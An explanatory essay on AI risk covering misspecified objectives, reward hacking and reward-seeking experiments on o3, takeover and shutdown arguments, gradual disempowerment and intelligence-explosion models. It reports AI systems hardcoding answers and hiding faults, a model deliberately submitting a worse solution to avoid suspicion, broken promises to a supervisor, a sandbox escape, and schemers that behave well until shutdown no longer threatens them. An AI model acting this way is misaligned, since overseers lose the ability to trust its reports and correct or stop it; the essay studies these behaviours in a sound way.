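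Grace's remark about faces and noses suggests an objection, since an objective learned from examples would rarely give anything people care about a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the clinic's robot maximises √*x* + *w*√*y*, where *w* should be 1. It then leaves 100*w*²/(1 + *w*²) hours for follow-up. With *w* at one half, that is 20 hours, and people's utility is only about 5% below its best. With *w* at one tenth, it is about one hour, and the loss is over 20%. So a moderate error in the weight does only moderate harm, as long as the objective correctly reflects diminishing returns. Without diminishing returns, a good can disappear even when its weight is nearly right. An objective that values every new-patient hour at 1 and every follow-up hour at 0.9 sends all 100 hours to new patients.

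Objectives can also contain things that should not be there. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. If the clinic's managers rewarded the number of tests ordered because they thought tests improved health, the robot might keep ordering tests long after they stopped helping anyone.

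Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. A robot could leave everything outside its objective unchanged, but this requires a robot that can avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. Alternatively, people could revise the objective at regular intervals, always including the goods that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the robot wastes nothing, does not obstruct the revisions, and does not change the world faster than people can react. If the robot might waste resources, only switching it off at once guarantees no loss in their model.

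The requirement about speed matters because Wiener's factory owner could have corrected his machine's purpose if he had found out in time. An objective that is ruinous at a fast pace can be safe at a slower one, so even someone who thinks the overall risk is small has a reason to go slowly.

### Gaming the measure

OpenAI's 2016 blog post *Faulty reward functions in the wild* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to go in circles to score points. The agent's designers had assumed that if it scored points, it would also finish the race.

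Language models now do similar things in ordinary programming work. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem, train on test data, and play down faults in their work. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tested whether such habits arise without instruction, using four games that each had a built-in loophole, such as a chance for the model to tamper with its reward or grade itself. Models often learned to exploit these loopholes.

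Whether developers can gradually eliminate reward hacking by closing the loopholes they notice depends largely on what a model has learned from each success. It may have learned a trick that works in only one setting, or it may have learned to look for whatever the score rewards, in which case it will look for another loophole when one is closed.

### Goals that match only in training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still got over the obstacles but ran past the coin, because it had learned the wrong goal.

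During training, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so training could not favour one over the other. Højmark and colleagues also mention a program that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

Something other than the reward must then determine which goal a system learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features, the ones that stand out, drive what agents go on to pursue. This fits badly with the strict version of Carlsmith's counting argument. But a system may still learn the wrong goal, because the features that stand out to it may not be the ones its designer had in mind.

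The usual remedy is to vary the training situations. If the coin appears in random places, an agent that just runs to the right will score badly, and training will correct it. This works when the developer foresees how the wrong goal differs from the intended one and can build situations that reveal the difference. Varied training cannot correct a wrong goal that earns full marks in every situation a grader scores.

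### Reward-seeking

A system may learn the goal of scoring well with its grader, which is whatever scores its output, usually an automatic process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) uses examples to distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. The boat agent hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of a reward. A model seeks reward without hacking it if it considers faking a test result but decides against it because the grader would probably notice. This model behaves as its developers hoped, but would stop doing so if it thought nobody was checking.

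Some models already reason this way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of a model called Claude Mythos, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Rendall and colleagues cite a July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. But such cases do not show how common the motive is, and a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

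To measure it, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, changed what models believed. They generated documents such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, set in a world where OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and another party prefers the opposite. They used about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a matching set with the preferences swapped. The documents describe only the parties' preferences, so the copies had no examples of AI behaviour to imitate.

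If *f* is the style in question, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, other party wants the opposite) − *R*(grader wants the opposite, other party wants *f*),

where *R* is the share of outputs in which the model uses *f*. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that ignores both parties has a gap of zero. The second party is essential. A model that has learned only that the grader likes a style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake.

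The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's 2025 model o3, all from before any safety training. They set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairings. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The model had therefore become more sensitive to the grader in particular, rather than more suggestible in general.

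Because coding style is harmless, the researchers also tested honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in the documents rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint's rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model had an incentive to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

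The late checkpoint's 87% rate of broken promises was about the same before it had seen any of the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. The 9% is more informative, because it means that the same model would mostly keep its word once it believed that honesty scored well. A developer who tested it under those conditions would have found a fairly honest model.

Experiments with specially trained models support the method. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, supplied two open models that it had trained until they cheated on coding tests. On one style of code, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had already judged the milder case. Højmark and colleagues also trained models to please one party, and the method usually identified the right one. It did less well with a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly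 towards the grader in three of four evaluations. The absolute size of a gap is therefore less reliable than a change in it.

The evidence for growth during training, though, comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a course project, and Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their own documents many times, warn that poor documents can produce a null result. The result is still a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has the effect it apparently had on o3.

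### Why training might favour it

Whether o3 was typical depends on what makes reward-seeking spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers checked it against several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

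A made-up example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of training, split evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 rounds of practice if there are ten kinds, but only ten rounds if there are a thousand. A habit of working out what the grader will reward gets all 10,000 rounds in both cases. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. A comment on the post adds that this requires practice in one environment to carry over to others.

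This is awkward for the coin game's remedy, since developers vary the training to stop a system from learning narrow wrong goals. But the same arithmetic works for a habit of figuring out what the *user* wants and doing it. That habit also applies everywhere, and it earns less reward than reward-seeking only where the grader makes mistakes. Variety alone favours general habits, and it favours the grader over the user only when the grading is flawed, which developers can work on reducing.

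Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that all do well in training, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. It mentions a countermeasure called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a loophole is acceptable there, so that exploiting it doesn't teach the model to defy them. Højmark and colleagues think this partly helps but can still have undesirable effects later.

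### Whether it helps that models understand people

Early writing on AI risk often described machines that take their instructions too literally, which today's language models rarely do. Yudkowsky, Soares and others associated with MIRI had argued for years that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down as an objective, and that this was a large part of the danger. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, who called this the historical value misspecification argument, replied that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary outcomes much as a sensible person would, so developers had something close to a usable statement of human values well before anyone had built a superintelligence. This is the strongest objection to the idea that developers will fail because they cannot say what they want.

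The standard reply, which Rendall and colleagues give, applies Dung's distinction between understanding and caring to instructions: an AI might know what its designers want and still follow the objective they gave it. The o3 experiment supplies an example in which the model understood what its developers wanted. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure. It then noted that its work is usually graded on passing tests, promised not to use the tool, and used it. Højmark and colleagues selected this transcript, but the 87% and 9% figures come from about 300 attempts each.

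That reply does not fully answer Barnett's point, which was about specification. A developer can use one model's judgement as the reward for another, and such a judge would detect if the complaints AI were rude or the clinic stopped following up its patients. This does much to close the kind of gap that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study. But training then rewards the system for whatever the judge approves, including what it approves by mistake, and a more capable system can find more of those mistakes. A system must also understand its judge well to aim at the judge's approval, so better understanding makes reward-seeking easier. Language models have made it much easier to state what people want, but not equally easy to produce a system that still pursues it when something less would also earn the reward.

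### Whether models pursue a single goal

Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists unpredictable or misaligned goals among the main risks of powerful AI, but argues that the usual picture of a model as a single-minded maximiser is mistaken. In his view, models absorb a wide range of human-like motives and characters from the text they learn to predict, and later training mostly selects among these instead of installing a new goal.

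If he is right, several arguments for catastrophe become weaker. The clinic's robot eliminated follow-up because it pursued one fixed objective to the extreme, and a system with many competing motives might never do that. A well-chosen character might also carry over to new situations, as a decent person's does. Some evidence fits this view. OpenAI notes that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated settings, as if it had taken on a bad character. Its researchers then found that training on beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the areas they had trained, even under adversarial pressure.

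*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a blog post, replies that Amodei's description of training as selection among characters may fit light reinforcement learning but not heavy reinforcement learning. Under enough training pressure, a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful to what the model does. If training only chose between human-like characters, the reasoning should stay broadly human-like. Developers are using more reinforcement learning, so Amodei's description may become less accurate.

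A system can also have a dangerous goal alongside other goals. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, so a model might focus on users in conversation and on graders when it writes code. Such a model could still cheat, as people with mixed motives do in exams. Amodei does not conclude that mixed motives are safe, and he worries, among other things, that a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction. His view weakens the argument that extinction is the expected outcome, because that argument relies on a system pursuing a goal relentlessly. It weakens the case for going slowly much less, since a system with many half-understood motives needs more testing than one with a single known aim.

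In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says he considers most current models pretty well aligned. He would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection slightly more than what a typical person would want, but he remains very worried about later models.

Good behaviour in today's models is evidence, but reward-seeking makes it harder to interpret. Suppose a developer catches a model lying and trains it to stop. The training might make the model more honest, or it might only teach the model that this grader checks for lies. The model would score equally well either way. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's result with beneficial traits wherever the model could tell what the evaluation was testing. One way to find out which has happened is to change the model's beliefs about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. This is slow,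 because they had to train 36 altered copies of every checkpoint for the coding-style tests alone.

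## How people could lose control

A developer who discovers that an AI system has the wrong goal can retrain it or switch it off if people still control it. People have lost control when they can no longer correct, stop or redirect the AI systems that shape their future.

Suppose a country lets an AI run its electricity grid. The AI might have a goal that conflicts with its operators' aims, and block their attempts to replace it. That would be a small takeover, in which an AI gains or keeps power against human resistance. Or the AI might be willing to hand the grid back, but the engineers who could run it have retired and nobody has trained their successors. When something like this happens across a whole society, it is called gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over so much to AI that they cannot take it back, even though no AI has seized anything.

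Grace points out that AI takeovers can be gradual too, since systems might slowly accumulate power and resources until they control the future. In a gradual takeover, unlike in gradual disempowerment, the systems are working against people. Better alignment would therefore prevent a takeover, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if every system did what its users asked.

### Takeover

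The usual argument that AI could take over, as Swoboda and colleagues describe it, starts with an AI that has a misspecified goal and, by instrumental convergence, a reason to resist correction. It becomes more capable than its makers, perhaps because AI now does the research that improves AI. By the time people notice a problem and try to shut the AI down or change its goal, it can stop them.

Much of the argument for that last step rests on advantages software has over people. Raising and training a surgeon or an engineer takes decades, but a company that has trained one capable AI can start another copy for the price of the computing. A hypothetical data centre running 100,000 copies, each at ten times human speed, would do the work of a million people who never slept. Rendall and colleagues note that AIs could in this way become far more numerous than humans, as well as more powerful.

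Copies might also coordinate better than people. Human conspiracies often fail because the members distrust one another or somebody talks, while copies of one model have the same weights and may well have the same aims. But if each copy wants a high score for itself, it has no reason to protect the others, and a developer could reward it for reporting what they are doing. Copies that all want the same change in the world would be much harder to turn against one another.

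Persuasion would let an AI get people to do what it couldn't do itself. A system that talks to millions of people a day can test arguments on a scale no politician can match, and people who regard it as a friend might object to switching it off. This advantage is hard to estimate, though. Researchers can test a chess program against the best human players, but they have no similar test for persuading a general to stage a coup, and some generals may be impossible to persuade.

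### Whether people could switch it off

The obvious objection is that people can cut the power to the computers an AI runs on. So far this has worked. In September 2026 an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

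As Wiener warned, an off switch is useful only if people realise in time that they need it. An AI that was a schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, would behave well until shutdown no longer threatened it. It might also have copied itself to computers its developer did not know about, in which case cutting the power to one data centre would achieve little.

Even people who suspect a problem may hesitate, because switching off a useful system is expensive. If *p* is the probability that the system is dangerous, *L* is the loss if it is dangerous and stays on, and *S* is the cost of switching it off, a simple expected-value rule is to switch it off when

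*p* > *S*/*L*.

Suppose *L*, the loss from leaving a dangerous system running, is $1 billion. If the system is a laboratory experiment and stopping it costs $1 million, a 0.1% suspicion that it is dangerous is enough to justify stopping it. If the same system runs the electricity grid and stopping it costs $300 million, its operators need to be more than 30% sure. To stay on, an AI would only have to keep suspicion below this threshold, which rises as people come to depend on the system and stopping it becomes more expensive.

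A broader version of the objection is that people will have many opportunities to intervene before any AI becomes powerful enough to resist. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the most popular arguments against the claim that AI poses an existential risk. The argument is reasonable if development is slow enough for people to investigate each warning and stopping is still practical. Both conditions are less likely to hold if companies and governments hurry.

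### What a takeover needs in the physical world

An AI also needs some way to act outside its computers. It might break into networked machines, pay or persuade people to work for it, or use weapons and robots that people have put under its control. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating that decision. They also mention the fear that AI could help states or other groups invent new biological weapons.

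Such weapons could kill enormous numbers of people, but an AI that used them would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips. If people were still supplying these, killing everyone would soon shut the AI down too. An extinction scenario therefore requires that machines can already keep the supply chain running, that the AI can build such machines quickly, or that it doesn't care about surviving. A takeover that left people alive and working for the AI would need much less automation.

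The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to doubt that superior intelligence would easily turn into physical dominance. As Rendall and colleagues report, some strategists fear that a superintelligence could make a rival's nuclear weapons useless by finding every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building a perfect missile defence. Fearon answers that the rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Decoys, for example, can be much cheaper than the interceptors needed to shoot them down, however clever the interceptor's designer is.

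Fearon wrote about one state's weapons against another's, so his argument applies to AI takeover only by analogy. It suggests that people could hold out against a much more intelligent opponent wherever defence is physically easier than attack. It is less reassuring if the opponent is already inside the defences. For example, an AI that handled a navy's communications would not need to search the ocean for that navy's submarines.

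The physical assumptions of the takeover argument become more plausible as people adopt AI, because a hostile system would not have to capture the factories, weapons and power stations that people had already connected to it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and boycott, but more because these institutions cannot run without people. We have never seen an economy or a state that could, so it is easy to overlook how much this matters.

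Firms pay people because they need workers, and make what people want because those workers spend their wages. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share had stayed near 60% for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. AI could compete with people at nearly all mental work, including whatever new jobs they moved to. Most people would then no longer get their income from wages, and firms would have less reason to make what those people need.

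Rising wages during automation would be weak evidence that people's position was secure. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and then collapse before it is complete. Wages rise at first because machines make the remaining human work more valuable.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens because they do not need to tax them. In a toy model, suppose a government cares only about its own budget. It spends *h* on each citizen's health and schooling, and gets back *a*√*h* in tax, where *a* reflects how much the citizen's work is worth. To maximize its surplus, *a*√*h* − *h*, it sets *h* = *a*²/4. With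 *a* = 20, the government spends 100 on each citizen. If competition from AI reduces *a* to 10, it spends 25, and if *a* falls to 2, it spends 1.

Real governments also face pressure from voters. If that pressure adds a benefit of *c*√*h* from spending *h* on citizens, the best level of spending becomes (*a* + *c*)²/4. This stays well above zero even when people's work is worth nothing, as long as *c* does not fall as well. Retired people, for example, do little paid work, but many democracies treat them generously because they vote.

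Kulveit and colleagues expect *c* to fall too. A government that ignores an election has to worry that the police will refuse orders, officials will resign and people will protest. AI systems could replace the police and officials, and could predict protests and break them up before they grew. Retired people's votes count partly because working people run the courts and staff the army, and retirees would lose that protection if AI systems took over those jobs.

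Norway is a useful test of the comparison with oil states. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests strong institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and civil servants, so it has never faced the full situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If institutions do need to come first, it would be wise for people to secure their rights before their labour loses its value, and fast adoption leaves less time for that.

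The argument about culture is more speculative. An ideology that ruins the people who hold it has tended to die out with them, which has limited how destructive ideologies become. If AI systems write, choose and pass on much of what circulates, a harmful idea might spread without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues' example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Sydney has done little harm, and people still decide most of what becomes popular.

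One of these institutions could try to make up for another's failure. If people lose their jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That could keep people comfortable, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that it would shift the burden to the state. People would then depend on the government for their income when it no longer needed them.

### How bad the result would be

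Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less influence over where the economy and the state are heading. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Permanent absolute disempowerment would clearly be an existential catastrophe. Relative disempowerment is more debatable. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential, but someone who cares mainly about health, leisure and family might accept it willingly. The danger is that their comfort would depend on the continued goodwill of institutions that people could no longer influence.

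*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a build-up of smaller disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose their influence without such an event, even while GDP and public services kept improving. That loss would be harder to notice, and the claim is also harder to refute, because apparent prosperity would not count against it.

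The process might stop before people permanently lost control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI progress will continue without interruption. Mass unemployment could instead lead to strikes, bans or a financial crash while people still had the power to change course. This makes a permanent loss of control less likely, but only if people react before their strikes and votes lose their force. A quick transition would give them less time to do so.

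### Why fast adoption is dangerous even with obedient systems

People could lose control even of an AI that does exactly what it is told. For example, a tax authority might use an AI that handles appeals better than its staff, and stop hiring trainees. If a tenth of the remaining experts leave each year, fewer than half will be left after seven years and about 12% after twenty. The authority could still switch the AI off at any time, but it could no longer handle the appeals without it.

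Kulveit and colleagues describe how a profession can start losing skills even before AI takes it over, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. Students avoid the profession because they expect AI to take it over, and firms stop investing in training for it. The resulting shortage of skilled people is then another reason to use AI.

Each of these choices can be sensible for the person or firm making it. An obedient AI would not necessarily help, because it serves its own user. It might warn a company's directors that everyone would be worse off if all companies replaced their staff, but the directors would still lose business if they alone kept theirs. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that society can gradually stop serving human interests even while each AI system follows the goals it was given.

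Adopting AI slowly gives people a chance to discover which tasks they regret handing over while they can still do them. If one hospital finds that its doctors can no longer diagnose patients without AI, other hospitals can keep up their own doctors' skills. If every hospital switches within the same two years, they will all discover the problem when nobody is left to teach the skill. But if nobody uses the extra time, going slowly will just postpone the problem, and Kulveit and colleagues say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

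This route to catastrophe doesn't depend on the premises about wrong goals and conflict, so doubts about those premises don't weaken it. It does assume that people's influence depends mostly on others needing their work, which is uncertain. It doesn't require superintelligence, because AI that was cheaper than people and about as good at most jobs would be enough.

### Control without understanding

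Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describe a way of losing control that falls between takeover and gradual disempowerment. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), they argue that perfect alignment might not be enough, because a system far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that, in their view, a system far smarter than its creators could become impossible to monitor, understand or steer, however well they designed it.

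People could lose control even of a perfectly aligned AI. It would stop when told to, but people would need to know when to tell it to stop. Suppose such an AI recommends rebuilding a country's financial system, and no economist can follow its reasons. The government is free to refuse, but it has no basis for deciding whether to. If the AI has usually been right, the government will probably approve this plan and the next one, and the AI will in effect be governing.

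Patients can sensibly trust surgeons whose work they don't understand, because other surgeons can judge that work. A superintelligence would have no human peers to judge its work. A mechanical check can sometimes replace expert judgment, as it did for Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no program can verify in the same way that a financial reform is good for people. A second AI could give an opinion, but people would then have to decide whether to trust that AI.

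Solving alignment would not guarantee that people stay in charge. They may lose control of an aligned superintelligence if they cannot follow what it is doing, though it might be good at explaining itself and might decline to act when people could not follow it. People might also give up control on purpose. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, Altman said in an interview that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, and that he and Brockman agree that giving it control would be a "terrible idea".

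### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both pictures in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity or the internet, but to spread slowly, as those did. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

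Narayanan and Kapoor argue that change will be slow, and they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful applications, and both from adoption. Methods can improve in months, while hospitals and courts take years to change how they work. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Safety was a major reason. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each stage had to be safe before engineers could expand to the next.

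They also argue that the debate should be about power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, a brilliant AI with no authority, money or machinery is not in a position to rule anyone, and AI that people use as a tool increases their own power.

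People who make the takeover argument often don't explain how high intelligence would lead to overwhelming power. This gap also undermines the case for racing, because whoever builds the most intelligent system might not end up with the power. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that companies and governments race because they equate intelligence with power and expect to hold that power themselves, and argues that no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence.

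The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions, even though hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis detector. In another survey, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The paper also argues that the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model in their own research immediately. The paper concedes that factories would be slower, since they need robots and new equipment.

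People can use an AI without giving it authority, so the number of users doesn't measure how much authority AI has. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly point out that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Yet Narayanan seems to expect a large transfer of authority eventually. In the forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, a reader notes that Narayanan imagines AI taking over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. If that happened in most large companies, even over several decades, much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear about the economy would have happened.

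*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that people have taken up AI unusually fast but that the effects do not yet show in the economy as a whole. This could mean that integration is slow, or that firms are still reorganising and the gains will come later. The sceptics were therefore right that widespread use does not transform an economy immediately. But oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual start does not mean AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. A more capable system might overcome some of the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by learning an organisation's procedures on the job, which electricity could not do.

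The AI Futures Project reports that the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI could go far beyond the best humans except in simple games such as chess. The mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that view. They are weaker evidence about politics or persuasion, where no computer can check an answer and a system has fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.

OpenAI's September incident also fits both views. An agent got out of an environment built to contain it, which fits the takeover argument, and people noticed and stopped the work, which fits the sceptics' view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to change their view of AI's future because of a single disappointing product. The same caution applies to a single escape or a single successful pause.

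Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument doesn't support rushing adoption. They expect people to stay in control largely because regulators, hospitals and courts will insist on testing AI before trusting it with important decisions. A government that removed those checks to speed up adoption would remove much of the basis for their optimism.

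## How fast AI could improve itself

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to notice a mistake and correct it. Testing an AI before trusting it, investigating a failure and passing a law all take time. If a much more capable generation of systems arrives every five years, people can finish much of this work before the next one, but they can't if one arrives every two months.

The main reason to expect a much faster pace is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives several reasons this could be dangerous. It would probably speed up capabilities more than it would speed up safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond. Each release could be a bigger jump, leaving people less chance to learn from the harms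 caused by moderately powerful systems. One misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all the systems that came after it. A lead of a few months could also become a very large lead in capability, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### A simple growth model

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs a further assumption, that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Without it, the gains could shrink with each generation. If the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, the second is 5% better than the first, the third is 2.5% better than the second, and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% better than the humans.

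It is hard to say what "better" means here. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) distinguishes an explosion in speed from an explosion in intelligence, and Ord notes that researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence. Recent models mostly measure efficiency instead, meaning how much AI research labour a fixed stock of computers can supply. In the model below, "capability" means only this efficiency. Ord regards such models as roughly a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

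Let *E* be all the research effort so far and *A* the capability it has produced. If each doubling of *E* yields *r* doublings of *A*, then *A* = *E*^*r* in suitable units. If AI supplies all the effort, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to *A*. Each doubling of capability then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the one before, but the effort arrives twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next few take this many months:

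| *r* | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1. When *r* is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The usual view is that some limit will stop it, but perhaps only after capability has grown by many orders of magnitude.

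Ord writes the same model in the form economists use, in which the rate at which *A* grows is proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β). λ is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate more of each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. *r* equals λ/β, so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

In *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish a loop in which AI improves only its own software from loops in which it also designs better chips or expands the industry that makes them. The software loop could move fastest because it doesn't require building factories first.

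### Whether ideas get harder too quickly

Thorstad argues against rapid self-improvement in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues list among what may be the strongest replies to the idea. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest step in a process limits its overall speed, that physical resources run out, and that enormous growth in computing power has brought much more modest growth in what computers can do.

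Computer chips are the standard example of ideas becoming harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of a chip took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. This is weaker evidence against an explosion than it sounds, because density doubled roughly 21 times in those years, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research than the last. If each doubling had also doubled the supply of researchers, as it might if the researchers were programs running on the chips, progress would have accelerated sharply. In the model, a 15% increase per doubling corresponds to an *r* of about 5.

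That figure comes from human researchers with growing budgets and new factories, and nobody knows whether AI software would behave similarly. But it shows that Thorstad's first point is not enough by itself, because the difficulty of finding ideas would have to grow faster than AI adds researchers. His point about the slowest step is harder to answer.

### What could slow it down

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

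(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, a company that multiplied its research labour by ten without buying more compute would progress only about three and a half times as fast. With compute fixed, *r* has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before progress speeds up. In the last row of the table, each doubling would take 97% as long as the one before instead of 71%, so progress would speed up only slightly. But better software might also make experiments need less compute, which would lower the threshold again.

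Tasks that AI cannot do also limit how fast it could improve itself. Suppose AI did 90% of research work instantly, while people did the other 10% at their old speed. Research would go ten times as fast, and it could speed up further only if the remaining 10% took less time.

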